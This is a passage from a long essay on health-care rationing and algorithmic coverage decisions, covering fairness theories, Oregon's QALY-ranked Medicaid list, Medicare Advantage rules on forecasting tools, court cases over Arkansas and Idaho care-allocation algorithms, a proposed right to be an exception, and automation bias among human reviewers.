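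A budget office would find this awkward, and critics of limited aggregation consider it a serious flaw. I think the alternatives are worse, because they either let enough sore shoulders outweigh any life or almost entirely ignore how many people are affected. But the cutoff of a fifth is invented, and Voorhoeve's test gives no exact figure to replace it.

### Lotteries

John Broome distinguishes fairness from the total good. In *Fairness* (1990), he argues that some people have a claim to a good because it is owed to them, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided, a lottery can give each person a chance at it instead of a share. People with equal claims should get equal chances, and people with stronger claims may deserve better chances.

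In a simple weighted lottery, the insurer gives each person tickets in proportion to their QALYs and treats the whole shoulder group if any member's ticket wins. Owen's chance is then 8/18, or 44%. If the insurer instead weights the two options by the largest single claim in each, his chance is 8/8.1, or 99%. A designer who chooses a weighted lottery therefore still has to decide whether the number of people in each option affects the weights.

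A lottery may also select an option that the planner thinks is worse, and a patient who loses the draw gets no health benefit from taking part. Broome accepts that the total good can sometimes outweigh fairness. Still, under a ranking, Graham could wait indefinitely behind people with more life-years to gain, while a lottery would give him a real chance each time.

### A rule that everyone would have chosen in advance

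One defense of maximizing the total does not treat society as one large person. John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would rationally choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. By this reasoning, a rule that later harms Owen might have been in his interest when he joined the insurance scheme.

Suppose 101 members know that one of them will develop Owen's condition and the other 100 will have painful shoulders, but not who will have which. A rule that favours the shoulders gives each member an expected

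$$\frac{100}{101} \times 0.1 \approx 0.099 \text{ QALYs},$$

while a rule that favours the heart operation gives each of them $8/101 \approx 0.079$. Everyone gains about a week of healthy life in expectation from the rule that will let one of them die.

This is the best argument for maximising, but it depends on nobody knowing their own risk. A member whose chance of the heart condition is above 1 in 81 expects more from the other rule. The average chance is 1 in 101, so a family history of heart disease could be enough to put someone above that threshold. Members might also reasonably prefer protection against a large loss even if it lowers their expected benefit, as people do when they buy house insurance. Harsanyi's measure of welfare already includes such attitudes to risk, but QALYs do not.

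Philosophers disagree about whether a rule that improves everyone's prospects in advance is still justified once the person it harms is identified. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends judging policies such as mass vaccination by each person's prospects beforehand. Critics answer that someone is certain to lose, and that this person's complaint is just as strong before anyone knows who they are.

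In Joan Pruitt's case, the reply counts against her insurer. Under the rules that apply to her plan, she is entitled to necessary nursing care. If her agreement in advance matters, it counts as agreement to those rules, not to a budget target that nobody showed her.

### The price of fairness

Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis gave planners a way to measure what a fair rule costs in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). If $T^*$ is the largest possible total and $T_F$ the total under the fair rule, then

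$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{T^* - T_F}{T^*}.$$

For the insurer, $T^*$ is 10. Giving the money to Owen yields 8, so the price is $(10-8)/10$, or 20%.

| Rule | Score for the 100 | Score for Owen | Result | Expected total | Price of fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 10 | 8 | Treat the 100 | 10 | 0% |
| Double weight for the worse off | 10 | 16 | Treat Owen | 8 | 20% |
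| Priority to the largest claim | 0.1 | 8 | Treat Owen | 8 | 20% |
| Lottery weighted by total benefit | 10 | 8 | 56% chance for the 100, 44% for Owen | 9.1 | 9% |

Bertsimas and colleagues also proved limits on how much of the total benefit a fair rule can lose when a planner can divide goods smoothly. Suppose each person could gain the same maximum if given everything, and the rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. With $n$ people, the share lost is at most $1 - 4n/(n+1)^2$, which is 11% for two people and 67% for ten. These are worst cases, and actual losses can be much smaller. Das describes work with colleagues in which giving priority to those who would gain most from help often reduced the total less than giving priority to the most vulnerable. They suggest this may partly explain why societies accept triage in emergencies, even though the sickest patients may feel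 abandoned.

The price is useful because a planner who calculates it has to state how much total benefit is lost by following a principle. But it is measured against the largest total, so every departure counts as a loss. The 20% here is a loss of 2 QALYs, and it would be the same whether one person or 100 people would have received them. The price also depends on accurate scores. If physiotherapy is really worth 0.08 QALYs to each patient, both options yield 8 QALYs and the price of choosing Owen is zero.

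### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to ration a whole public insurance programme by cost per QALY. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for organ transplants through Medicaid. Later that year, seven-year-old Coby Howard needed a bone marrow transplant for leukaemia and died amid heavy publicity. Medicaid then covered only 57% of Oregonians below the poverty line. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes how John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who led the state senate, proposed to cover all of them and pay for it by dropping the least valuable treatments.

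A commission of 11 people had to rank the treatments. It asked doctors how well each one worked, and hired researchers who interviewed 1,001 residents by telephone about how bad various symptoms would be. For each pairing of a condition with a treatment, staff then calculated

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{(\text{quality of life with treatment} - \text{quality without}) \times \text{years the benefit lasts}}.$$

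The legislature would fund the list from the top until the money ran out. According to lecture notes by Baker (1999), the 1990 calculation covered about 1,600 categories and put the cost of removing an inflamed appendix at \$122 per QALY.

In figures published in 1991 by David Hadorn, a doctor and health policy researcher, capping a tooth had almost the same cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the woman.

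| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years | Cost per QALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capping a tooth | \$38 | 0.08 | 4 | \$119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | \$4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | \$118 |

Oregon could cap about 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and either purchase would yield about 34 QALYs. The arithmetic in the state's cost-effectiveness formula was correct, but *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) reports that the commissioners found the ranking so contrary to their judgement that they never sent it to the legislature. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by programme staff members DiPrete and Coffman, explains that cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, had outranked costlier care for very serious conditions.

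### The rule of rescue

Hadorn blamed the failure on a conflict between cost-effectiveness and the "rule of rescue". The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined that phrase in 1986 for the urge to save people facing death, whatever the cost. His examples, quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue in its approach to highly*, include throwing a rope to someone who is drowning and sending teams to search for people trapped by snow.

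The rule combines a preference for people with a great deal to lose and a preference for people we can identify. Scanlon's comparison of complaints can support the first. *The rule of rescue* (2003) lists the second, a preference for identifiable over statistical lives, among the rule's features. The second is much harder to defend, because a person whom a screening programme would have saved loses as much as Coby Howard did, even if nobody can identify them.

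Other explanations of Oregon's failure don't involve ethics. According to Baker, the economist and doctor David Eddy defended the method, arguing that a ranking that only confirmed people's intuitions would be useless and that some critics had ignored costs. Minor conditions may also have been rated as worse than they are. Baron and Ubel describe a survey that asked people to rate a pea-sized cyst on the hand that caused mild pain once a month. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 100 is perfect health, the average answer was 92. Taken literally, that rating implies that curing 12 or 13 such cysts would do as much good as saving a life.

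Baron and Ubel also tested whether people attend less to cost when they look at a finished list. They asked 70 people to rate 16 treatments with the costs in view, then showed each person the ranking those ratings implied. A third left the ranking unchanged. The others tended to move expensive treatments up, but the average correlation between cost and these changes was only 0.11.

That effect is too weak to explain the revolt by itself. Inflated scores for minor conditions could explain more of it, which would make the failure partly a proxy gap. But better scores would not remove the underlying disagreement, because enough small benefits would still outrank saving a life.

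Britain has had similar disputes. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* reports that local health authorities began to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin after a public outcry in 2005. In 2009 NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, relaxed its cost-effectiveness limit for some life-extending drugs for patients near the end of life.

### What replaced the formula

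Oregon's commissioners sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Care that prevents death and brings full recovery from an acute illness ranked first, followed by maternity care. Treatments that barely improve life ranked last. The commissioners then ranked the treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost, and moved some by hand. This came close to meeting the largest claims first and spending what remained on smaller ones. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that legislators voted that year to raise Medicaid spending by 10% and fund the first 587 of the 709 items on the list.

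The federal government rejected this version in August 1992 because of how the state had measured quality of life. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the decision. Officials argued that people without a disability systematically undervalue life with one, and that the telephone survey had introduced this bias into the ranking. Oregon replied that the survey had limited influence, but its own analysis showed that replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments at least 30 places, and one 161 places. Federal officials also objected that the plan would cover liver transplants for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it, with no apparent medical reason for the difference.

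Some Oregonians suspected that President Bush did not want voters to associate him with rationing in an election year, and Bodenheimer calls the stated grounds "somewhat questionable". I think the objection to the survey was sound, whatever the motive. After the commission removed the survey data and relied more on its own judgement, about 85% of the items kept nearly the same rank. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994.

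In its first three years, the plan added about 100,000 people to Medicaid. The share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 14% to 12% between 1991 and 1995, while the national share rose from 14% to 15%. The plan also covered transplants, which the state had refused to Coby Howard, for everyone in the programme. These results are evidence for setting priorities across a population.

The list also denied fewer treatments in practice than on paper. Most members belonged to health plans whose medical directors could approve treatments below the line at the plan's expense, and often did. One plan paid \$75,000 for an unproven treatment for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour. Federal officials resisted attempts to cut more items, and the line has not moved since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

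Even a good ranking of treatments can fail an individual, because each item covers many patients. The Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) criticised Oregon's list for putting patients with very good and very poor prospects under the same item. This is a prediction gap, because an item's rank doesn't reflect each patient's prospects.

Under the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026), Oregon will begin approving or refusing care by medical necessity on January 1, 2027, instead of by position on its ranked list. The list had 641 lines in 2026, 470 of them funded. The agency estimated that covering the extra services would raise its payments to health plans by 0.7%. That is a small increase given the moral importance of the funding line for three decades, though it might have been larger if the state had been free to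 exclude more services.

### Prevention and decisions about individuals

Some population-level objectives raise few of these problems. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished the question of why a particular patient has high blood pressure from the question of why high blood pressure is common among London civil servants and rare among Kenyan nomads. The answers can differ, because a cause that affects everyone in a population cannot explain why one member is ill and another is not.

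Rose also showed why it can be a mistake to concentrate on people at high risk. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of a stroke and 500 people each have a 10% chance. The larger group will have about 100 strokes and the smaller group 50, so even a perfect treatment for the high-risk patients would leave two-thirds of the strokes. Reducing salt in everyone's bread could reach both groups, but each person would gain very little. Rose called this the prevention paradox.

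Someone who eats less salt receives a small chance of a very large benefit, whereas a shoulder patient in Owen's case receives a small benefit for certain. If a prevention programme gave each of 100 people a 1 in 80 chance of eight more years, each would again gain 0.1 QALYs on average, but the programme would save an average of 1.25 people from a loss as large as Owen's. Scanlon's reason for ignoring the small claims would then be much weaker, because some of the 100 people would have complaints as large as Owen's if the insurer refused to fund the programme.

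Population aims are easiest to defend when a measure applies to everyone, places little burden on each person and deprives no one of something they urgently need. Rose warned that because each person's expected benefit is small, even a small risk can outweigh it. A preventive drug for healthy people therefore needs better evidence of safety than the removal of a harmful exposure does.

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, who also wrote the critique of the UK liver score, examine the contrary case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and make decisions about those people on that basis. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they studied eight consequential systems and found that the same criticisms applied to all of them. Besides proxy gaps and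 prediction gaps, they found that people have little chance to contest the result and that an accurate prediction may not show which action would help. They conclude that developers should have to justify using such a system before anyone deploys it.

Their argument is mainly that these systems fail by their own standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness. That would not settle Owen's case, where every number is correct. Nor does it show that the alternatives are better, since a tired reviewer can also misjudge a patient and give no reasons. But the burden of proof seems right for decisions that can take away something a person is owed, because that person rarely has the data to prove the system wrong.

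The same forecast can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. Pruitt's insurer can use its 17-day average to decide how many nursing beds to contract for next year, because long and short stays largely offset one another across thousands of patients, but it cannot use that average to decide when Pruitt should go home.

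## The legal duty to decide on individual circumstances

US law already prohibits Joan Pruitt's insurer from sending her home because the average patient was ready by day 17. The regulation on coverage in private Medicare plans, 42 CFR 422.101, requires an insurer to decide whether care is medically necessary by applying Medicare's coverage criteria and judging whether the care is reasonable and necessary. The insurer must also consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes, and involve its medical director where appropriate. It may not deny basic Medicare benefits based on any criterion outside the regulation, which has none about budgets or other members' needs. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, these requirements were still in place after amendments in April 2026.

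### What an insurer may do with a forecast

CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a February memo to insurers, explains how the regulation applies to algorithms. Insurers may use software to help make coverage decisions, but they break the rule if the algorithm bases a decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes.

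One of the memo's examples closely matches Pruitt's case. An insurer may predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but it may not end her care on that prediction alone. Her coverage may stop only if she no longer qualifies for that level of care at that time, and the insurer can establish this only by reassessing her before it sends the notice ending coverage. If she files a fast appeal, the insurer must prove that its decision was correct.

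Even this procedure involves a small forecast, because of the two days' notice. A reviewer who assesses Pruitt on day 15 has to predict her condition on day 17. That is much safer than predicting it from her admission file.

Insurers can write their own criteria where Medicare's are incomplete, as long as they publish them and base them on widely used treatment guidelines or good clinical research. CMS adds that they may not use AI to change published criteria over time. This would bar an insurer from using a model's forecast as the standard for coverage and then retraining the model on stays the insurer had cut short.

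The rule is hard to enforce because it governs the reasons for a decision, and a patient sees only the decision letter. An insurer could reassess everyone on the forecast day but expect its reviewers to confirm the forecast, roughly as the nH Predict plaintiffs allege, and each file would still contain the right documents.

### Other insurance, and the states

Protection outside Medicare Advantage depends on the type of insurance. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that Medicaid's managed care rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services, but don't mention AI. Employer plans must give every claim a "full and fair" review, and federal officials have not yet explained what that means when software does part of the review.

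California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, is one of the most specific state laws. A tool used to review care must rely on the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and may not base its determination solely on a group dataset. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

Other states have adopted parts of this approach. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to issue such a denial, Alabama requires AI tools to use the patient's clinical history, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect automated systems at any time. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four states passed bills in 2025 to stop insurers using AI to deny care. The bills differ in wording, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a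 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit denials based solely on an algorithm, while Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

These laws reach fewer people than one might expect from their number. Federal law generally exempts health plans from state insurance rules when the employer pays the medical claims itself, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Federal Medicare law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would probably not help Pruitt even if she lived in California. Most of the state laws cover only decisions about medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the policy excludes the treatment.

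The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, an executive order set up a Justice Department group to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. The administration's 2026 legislative framework asks Congress to replace "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general consumer protections. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that executive orders cannot override state laws in this way, though the threat of a federal lawsuit still puts pressure on states. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported on May 26 that Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care and that states were still enacting their own.

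If Congress does act, the survival of a rule about denials may depend largely on whether a court sees it as AI regulation or as ordinary insurance law. Arizona's rule may be easier to defend than most because it bans relying solely on someone else's recommendation, whether that comes from software or a colleague.

### Arkansas replaces nurses' judgement with categories

People can lose home care when a state removes individual judgement from the decision. Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, describe the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, an Arkansas man who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and change position. His parents care for him at home. Medicaid used to pay for 56 hours of that care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. After the state adopted an algorithm in 2016, Medicaid paid for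 32 hours, although his condition had not changed.

Under the new system, an assessor still visited each person and asked a long list of questions. Software then used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category with a fixed number of hours of care. A nurse who thought the number was too low could no longer change it. Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, though those who met special criteria, such as needing a breathing machine, could get more. The previous limits were 48 hours for older people and 56 for younger ones.

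The state made the change partly because federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. State officials also said that nurses' discretion invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that many people gained hours from the change.

The number of people who lost hours is uncertain, but the plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, estimates in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the state cut care for about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme. The plaintiffs in the state lawsuit said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Midpage's summary (2017) lists missed meals, unchanged soiled clothing, and a greater risk of falls among the consequences.

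The plaintiffs won repeatedly, mostly because of how the state had introduced the system. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not given people adequate notice of how it now calculated their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order protecting Ledgerwood and the other plaintiffs from cuts while their case continued. It agreed that the cuts would cause irreparable harm and that the state had probably failed to announce the new method properly. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule correctly.

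None of these rulings gave anyone a right to a nurse's judgement. When Legal Aid argued that the state could return to the old method, a CMS official replied that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Less than six years later, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the recommendations of each patient's doctor. The two positions are compatible, because a doctor's recommendation is only one of the things an insurer must consider, but the agency treated clinical judgement differently in the two programmes.

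By June 2018, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people were due for annual assessments, because the state said it had no lawful way to carry out the assessments. It replaced the algorithm in 2019. De Liban told The Markup (*Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?*, 2020) that the new assessment found about 30% of people already in the programme ineligible.

### Which cuts were mistakes

Some people lost hours of care because of faulty software. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old plaintiff in the federal case, got her hours back after Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the assessment system, checked her category by hand during the court proceedings and found that the software had put her in the wrong one. The vendor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly and used a version of the algorithm that left out problems related to diabetes. The Markup reports that these faults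 reduced care for hundreds of people.

The vendor accepted that the cerebral palsy fault was its error. The diabetes omission is harder to classify as an error. Fries told the state that the omission had reduced care for about 19% of people in the programme, but he considered the choice between the two versions marginal, and New York used the same one.

Other cuts would have survived perfect code.

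| Cause of lost hours | Type | Would correct code restore the hours? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong coding of cerebral palsy | Coding error | Yes, at least in part |
| Version without diabetes | Disputed | Only if the state chose the other version |
| Limit below 40 hours for most people | Design | No |
| Nurses unable to change the category | Design | No |

Because Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy, the coding error may explain part of his loss. But unless he met one of the special criteria, the limit alone would account for more than 16 of the 24 hours he lost. The algorithm set only how much care each category received relative to the others. State officials decided how many hours to assign to each, so the overall size of the cuts was a political choice.

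*Calculated Need*, a report from the technology and justice advocacy group Upturn, argues that the algorithms states use to decide who qualifies for home care are political and budgetary tools that control access instead of meeting people's needs. The Arkansas limits fit that description. A cap is not necessarily wrongful, since no state can provide unlimited care, but officials should have to defend it as a budget decision instead of presenting it as a measurement of need.

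Notice laws can't stop a state from making an intended cut if it announces the cut properly. Disability law can sometimes go further. *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), from the disability rights organisation DREDF, discusses a federal appeals case in which a new way of allocating budgets systematically reduced care hours without any calculation error. The court recognised that the cuts put people at serious risk of having to move into institutions. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Olmstead* (1999) that unjustified institutionalisation can be unlawful discrimination, so the claim depended on how the cuts affected people, and a better explanation from the state would not have defeated it.

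### Idaho's budget formula

In Idaho, a federal court examined the formula itself, which the state had introduced in 2011 to set care budgets for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. More than 4,000 of them became part of a class action. An assessor scored each person's need for help with activities such as eating and dressing, then typed the scores into a "Budget Tool" that calculated the person's budget. Managers could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and the state did not define that phrase.

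Some budgets fell by as much as 42%. The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, who represented the plaintiffs, told The Markup that officials who heard appeals would say they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge found that the state had built the tool from a small, unrepresentative data set. According to the ACLU, officials had discarded most of their original data because it was so flawed, and used the rest. Assessors had to copy large amounts of information by hand, which the judge said created a "high likelihood of human error". The state knew the tool needed updating every year to reflect current costs, but did not update it. It also never checked whether the budgets met people's needs, and did not let people see their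 full assessment results. The court ruled that these failures violated the constitutional right to due process, and the state later agreed to change the system.

Unlike a typing mistake, which is an operational error that a clerk can correct, the outdated costs and unrepresentative data could produce the wrong budget even when the tool ran exactly as written. Idaho could be responsible for that result without having intended it. Better data would have improved the average budget, but some people would still have needed more than others with the same scores, and the vague "health and safety" exception was their only way to get more.

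According to Brown and colleagues, due process requires such systems to provide notice, a chance to challenge the decision, standards that people can find out, and a result that is not arbitrary. A state could meet all four requirements with a formula. Plaintiffs also don't always ask for discretion. Nicholas Bessey, in a newer suit described in the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, asks a court to make Nebraska use an objective assessment process that complies with the law.

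### What "individualised" can mean

The nurse who recommended 56 hours for Ledgerwood also relied on other cases. She knew what people with cerebral palsy tend to need because she had trained with and visited others who had it. No clinician could make an individualised decision without drawing on what they know about other people.

SB 1120 allows for this by prohibiting only decisions based *solely* on a group dataset, but insurers could use that word to avoid the prohibition. A tool like nH Predict uses Pruitt's own age, diagnosis and mobility to find her group, so her insurer could argue that the forecast is based partly on her individual facts, even though it is an average of other people's stays. On that reading, the law would prohibit little more than a tool that gave every patient the same answer.

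A more useful test is whether new facts about the patient could change the decision. Suppose Pruitt's physiotherapist reports on day 15 that she can't climb her front steps. If a reviewer can compare that fact with the coverage criteria and extend her stay, the decision is individual in the sense that matters, even though everything the reviewer knows about hip fractures comes from other patients. If no one can take the fact into account, adding more inputs to the model will help only the patients whose circumstances the developers anticipated. CMS's requirement to reassess the patient fits this test well, but the Arkansas categories fail it.

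Deciding case by case makes results less consistent. Two nurses may give the same person different hours, and a persuasive family may get more than a quiet one. One compromise is to let a formula set a starting point and let clinicians depart from it if they record their reasons. Fries says he advises states to leave people some room to adjust his system's results and to phase in any reductions, and that Arkansas did not listen.

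### The right to be an exception

A decision should get more individual attention when the person has more to lose. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) develops this idea into a proposed legal right and compares it with the US Supreme Court's treatment of sentencing. Legislatures may set mandatory minimum sentences for many crimes, but in 1976 the court struck down mandatory death sentences because a penalty that severe requires considering the individual offender.

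Under their proposal, nobody may presume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before a decision-maker applies the rule in a way that could harm someone, it has to do three things:

1. Assess how much harm the decision could do.
2. Show that the rule takes enough of the person's circumstances into account.
3. Show that the decision allows for the remaining uncertainty, or that the software communicates it clearly to the human who decides.

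The third condition distinguishes the proposal from a simple demand for more data. A longer questionnaire can reduce uncertainty that comes from missing information, but not uncertainty about events nobody can foresee, such as whether a patient will catch pneumonia next month. When both the possible harm and the uncertainty are high, Cen and Raghavan want the decision-maker to choose the less harmful option.

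Daniel, a hypothetical 44-year-old, has muscular dystrophy and severe epilepsy. A state formula gives everyone in his programme 20 hours of care a week, plus 12 for muscular dystrophy and 4 for epilepsy, so Daniel gets 36. These additions are right on average for people with only one of the two conditions. But after a seizure Daniel is too weak to turn himself over, so he needs someone within reach for the eight hours a day when his sister can't be with him, which is 56 hours a week.

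The formula includes both of his diagnoses but can't represent their combined effect. The state could add a term for the combination, but only three of its past clients had both conditions. Suppose they needed 30, 50 and 70 hours. The average is 50, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 100 hours. As with the narrower groups for Pruitt's forecast, making the formula more individual would make its estimate for Daniel less certain.

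The first condition is easy to apply to Daniel, because leaving him alone could kill him. The formula fails the second because it omits the interaction that matters most. It fails the third because it outputs "36" for him with the same apparent confidence as for anyone else. The state should therefore send a nurse before it cuts his hours. She may never have met anyone with both of his medical conditions, but she can watch him try to turn over and ask his sister what happens during a seizure.

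The right would entitle Daniel to that consideration, but not to 56 hours. If the nurse found that medication had stopped his seizures, the state could give him 36 hours without violating the right. The state could also violate the right by skipping that consideration, even if 36 hours was the correct amount. Cen and Raghavan compare this to a judge who sentences people by flipping a coin, which is unacceptable no matter how often the coin is right.

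They do not specify how certain a decision-maker has to be. One way to set a threshold is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that Daniel needs more than the formula gives him, $H$ the harm of wrongly cutting his hours, and $K$ the harm of wrongly leaving them in place. The expected harm of the cut is smaller only if

$$pH < (1-p)K, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{K}{H+K}.$$

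If a wrongful cut is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary payment, the state should cut only when $p$ is below 10%. Two of the three earlier clients needed more than 36 hours, so the records don't show that $p$ is that low. Someone still has to choose the ratio, and a budget office and a patient will probably choose different ones.

Cen and Raghavan also suggest a procedure for challenging decisions, modelled on US employment discrimination law. Daniel would first show that the state had failed one of the three conditions. The state could answer that a different decision would have required significant resources or done disproportionate harm to other people. Daniel could then propose a practical alternative, such as a nurse's visit for anyone whose combination of conditions appears fewer than 20 times in the records. If 160 of the programme's 8,000 clients qualified, the state would have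 to arrange a visit for each of them.

The defence in the second step lets the state rely on the population-level objective again. This would be reasonable for a home-care programme with a fixed budget, but it could defeat the claims of the people whose care costs most. Medicare's rules give Pruitt's insurer no such defence. The proposal gives little guidance on donor livers, since refusing either Graham or Nadia could be fatal and there is no less harmful option.

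### Whether a clinician's signature is enough

Most of these rules rely on a human reviewer, as does WISeR, where a clinician must confirm each medical denial. But human review can be cursory. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compared the tests and procedures on each claim with those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. When they didn't match, a company doctor could refuse the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

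Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, did not use AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, low-cost services. It also said the review happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

The last point matters because a refused bill for a blood test is much less serious than a lost place in a nursing facility. The 1.2-second average may also understate how much thought doctors gave, since a doctor might check the list once and apply it to a whole batch. But the patient may still have to pay. Whatever the merits of the list, this was not an individual review, because a doctor who hasn't opened the file can't know whether there was a second reason for the test.

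According to KFF, the US labour department brought a case over a similar practice, accusing a large administrator of employers' health plans of refusing claims automatically and in bulk without judging medical necessity in each one. The company settled and set up a fund to compensate patients for improper denials. A state law that prohibits decisions made "solely" by an algorithm might not stop a doctor from approving a batch of denials, but Arizona's requirement to review each denial individually should.

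Reviewers who do open the file may still defer to the software. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a usually reliable automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

Expertise helps but doesn't solve the problem. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

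Other studies are more encouraging. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2014) tested family doctors on prescribing decisions before and after they saw computer advice that was sometimes wrong. The doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 5% of cases, but their overall accuracy rose from 50% to 58%. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault.

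The hotline staff had information that the score left out and the authority to act on it. A coverage reviewer with a productivity target and a two-line summary has neither. None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers, so they can't show how often a wrong forecast leads to a wrongful denial, but they give good reason to doubt that a reviewer's signature proves independent judgement.

An insurer could make the review more independent by having the reviewer read Pruitt's notes and record a decision before seeing the forecast. If the decision and the forecast differed, the reviewer would phone the facility. This takes longer than approving the forecast, but the insurer could let software approve clear cases without review, which would give clinicians more time for patients who might be refused. Neither SB 1120 nor the Medicare Advantage rule prevents automatic approval as long as the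 coverage criteria are met.

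## Detecting and measuring wrongful denials

An insurer's published statistics can be the same whether its doctors read every file or only sign the letters. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million of the nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests they decided in 2024. If 13% of those denials were wrong and every approval was right, the insurers would have decided 99% of requests correctly but wrongly denied about 530,000.

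Total savings are no better a check, because a wrongful denial saves as much as a correct one. Ending Joan Pruitt's coverage on day 17 saves her insurer \$5,400 whether or not she can climb her front steps. Ending it then also makes the forecast look accurate. The model predicted a 17-day stay, the insurer stopped paying on day 17, Pruitt went home, and the billing records show a 17-day stay.

### Missing outcomes

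Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. A risk score is supposed to predict what defendants will do if a judge releases them, but nobody learns this about the defendants who stay in jail.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines this problem in patients who have had a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and a model that predicted no recovery looks correct. Testing the model only on patients whose doctors could observe whether they recovered therefore gives a misleading estimate of its accuracy.

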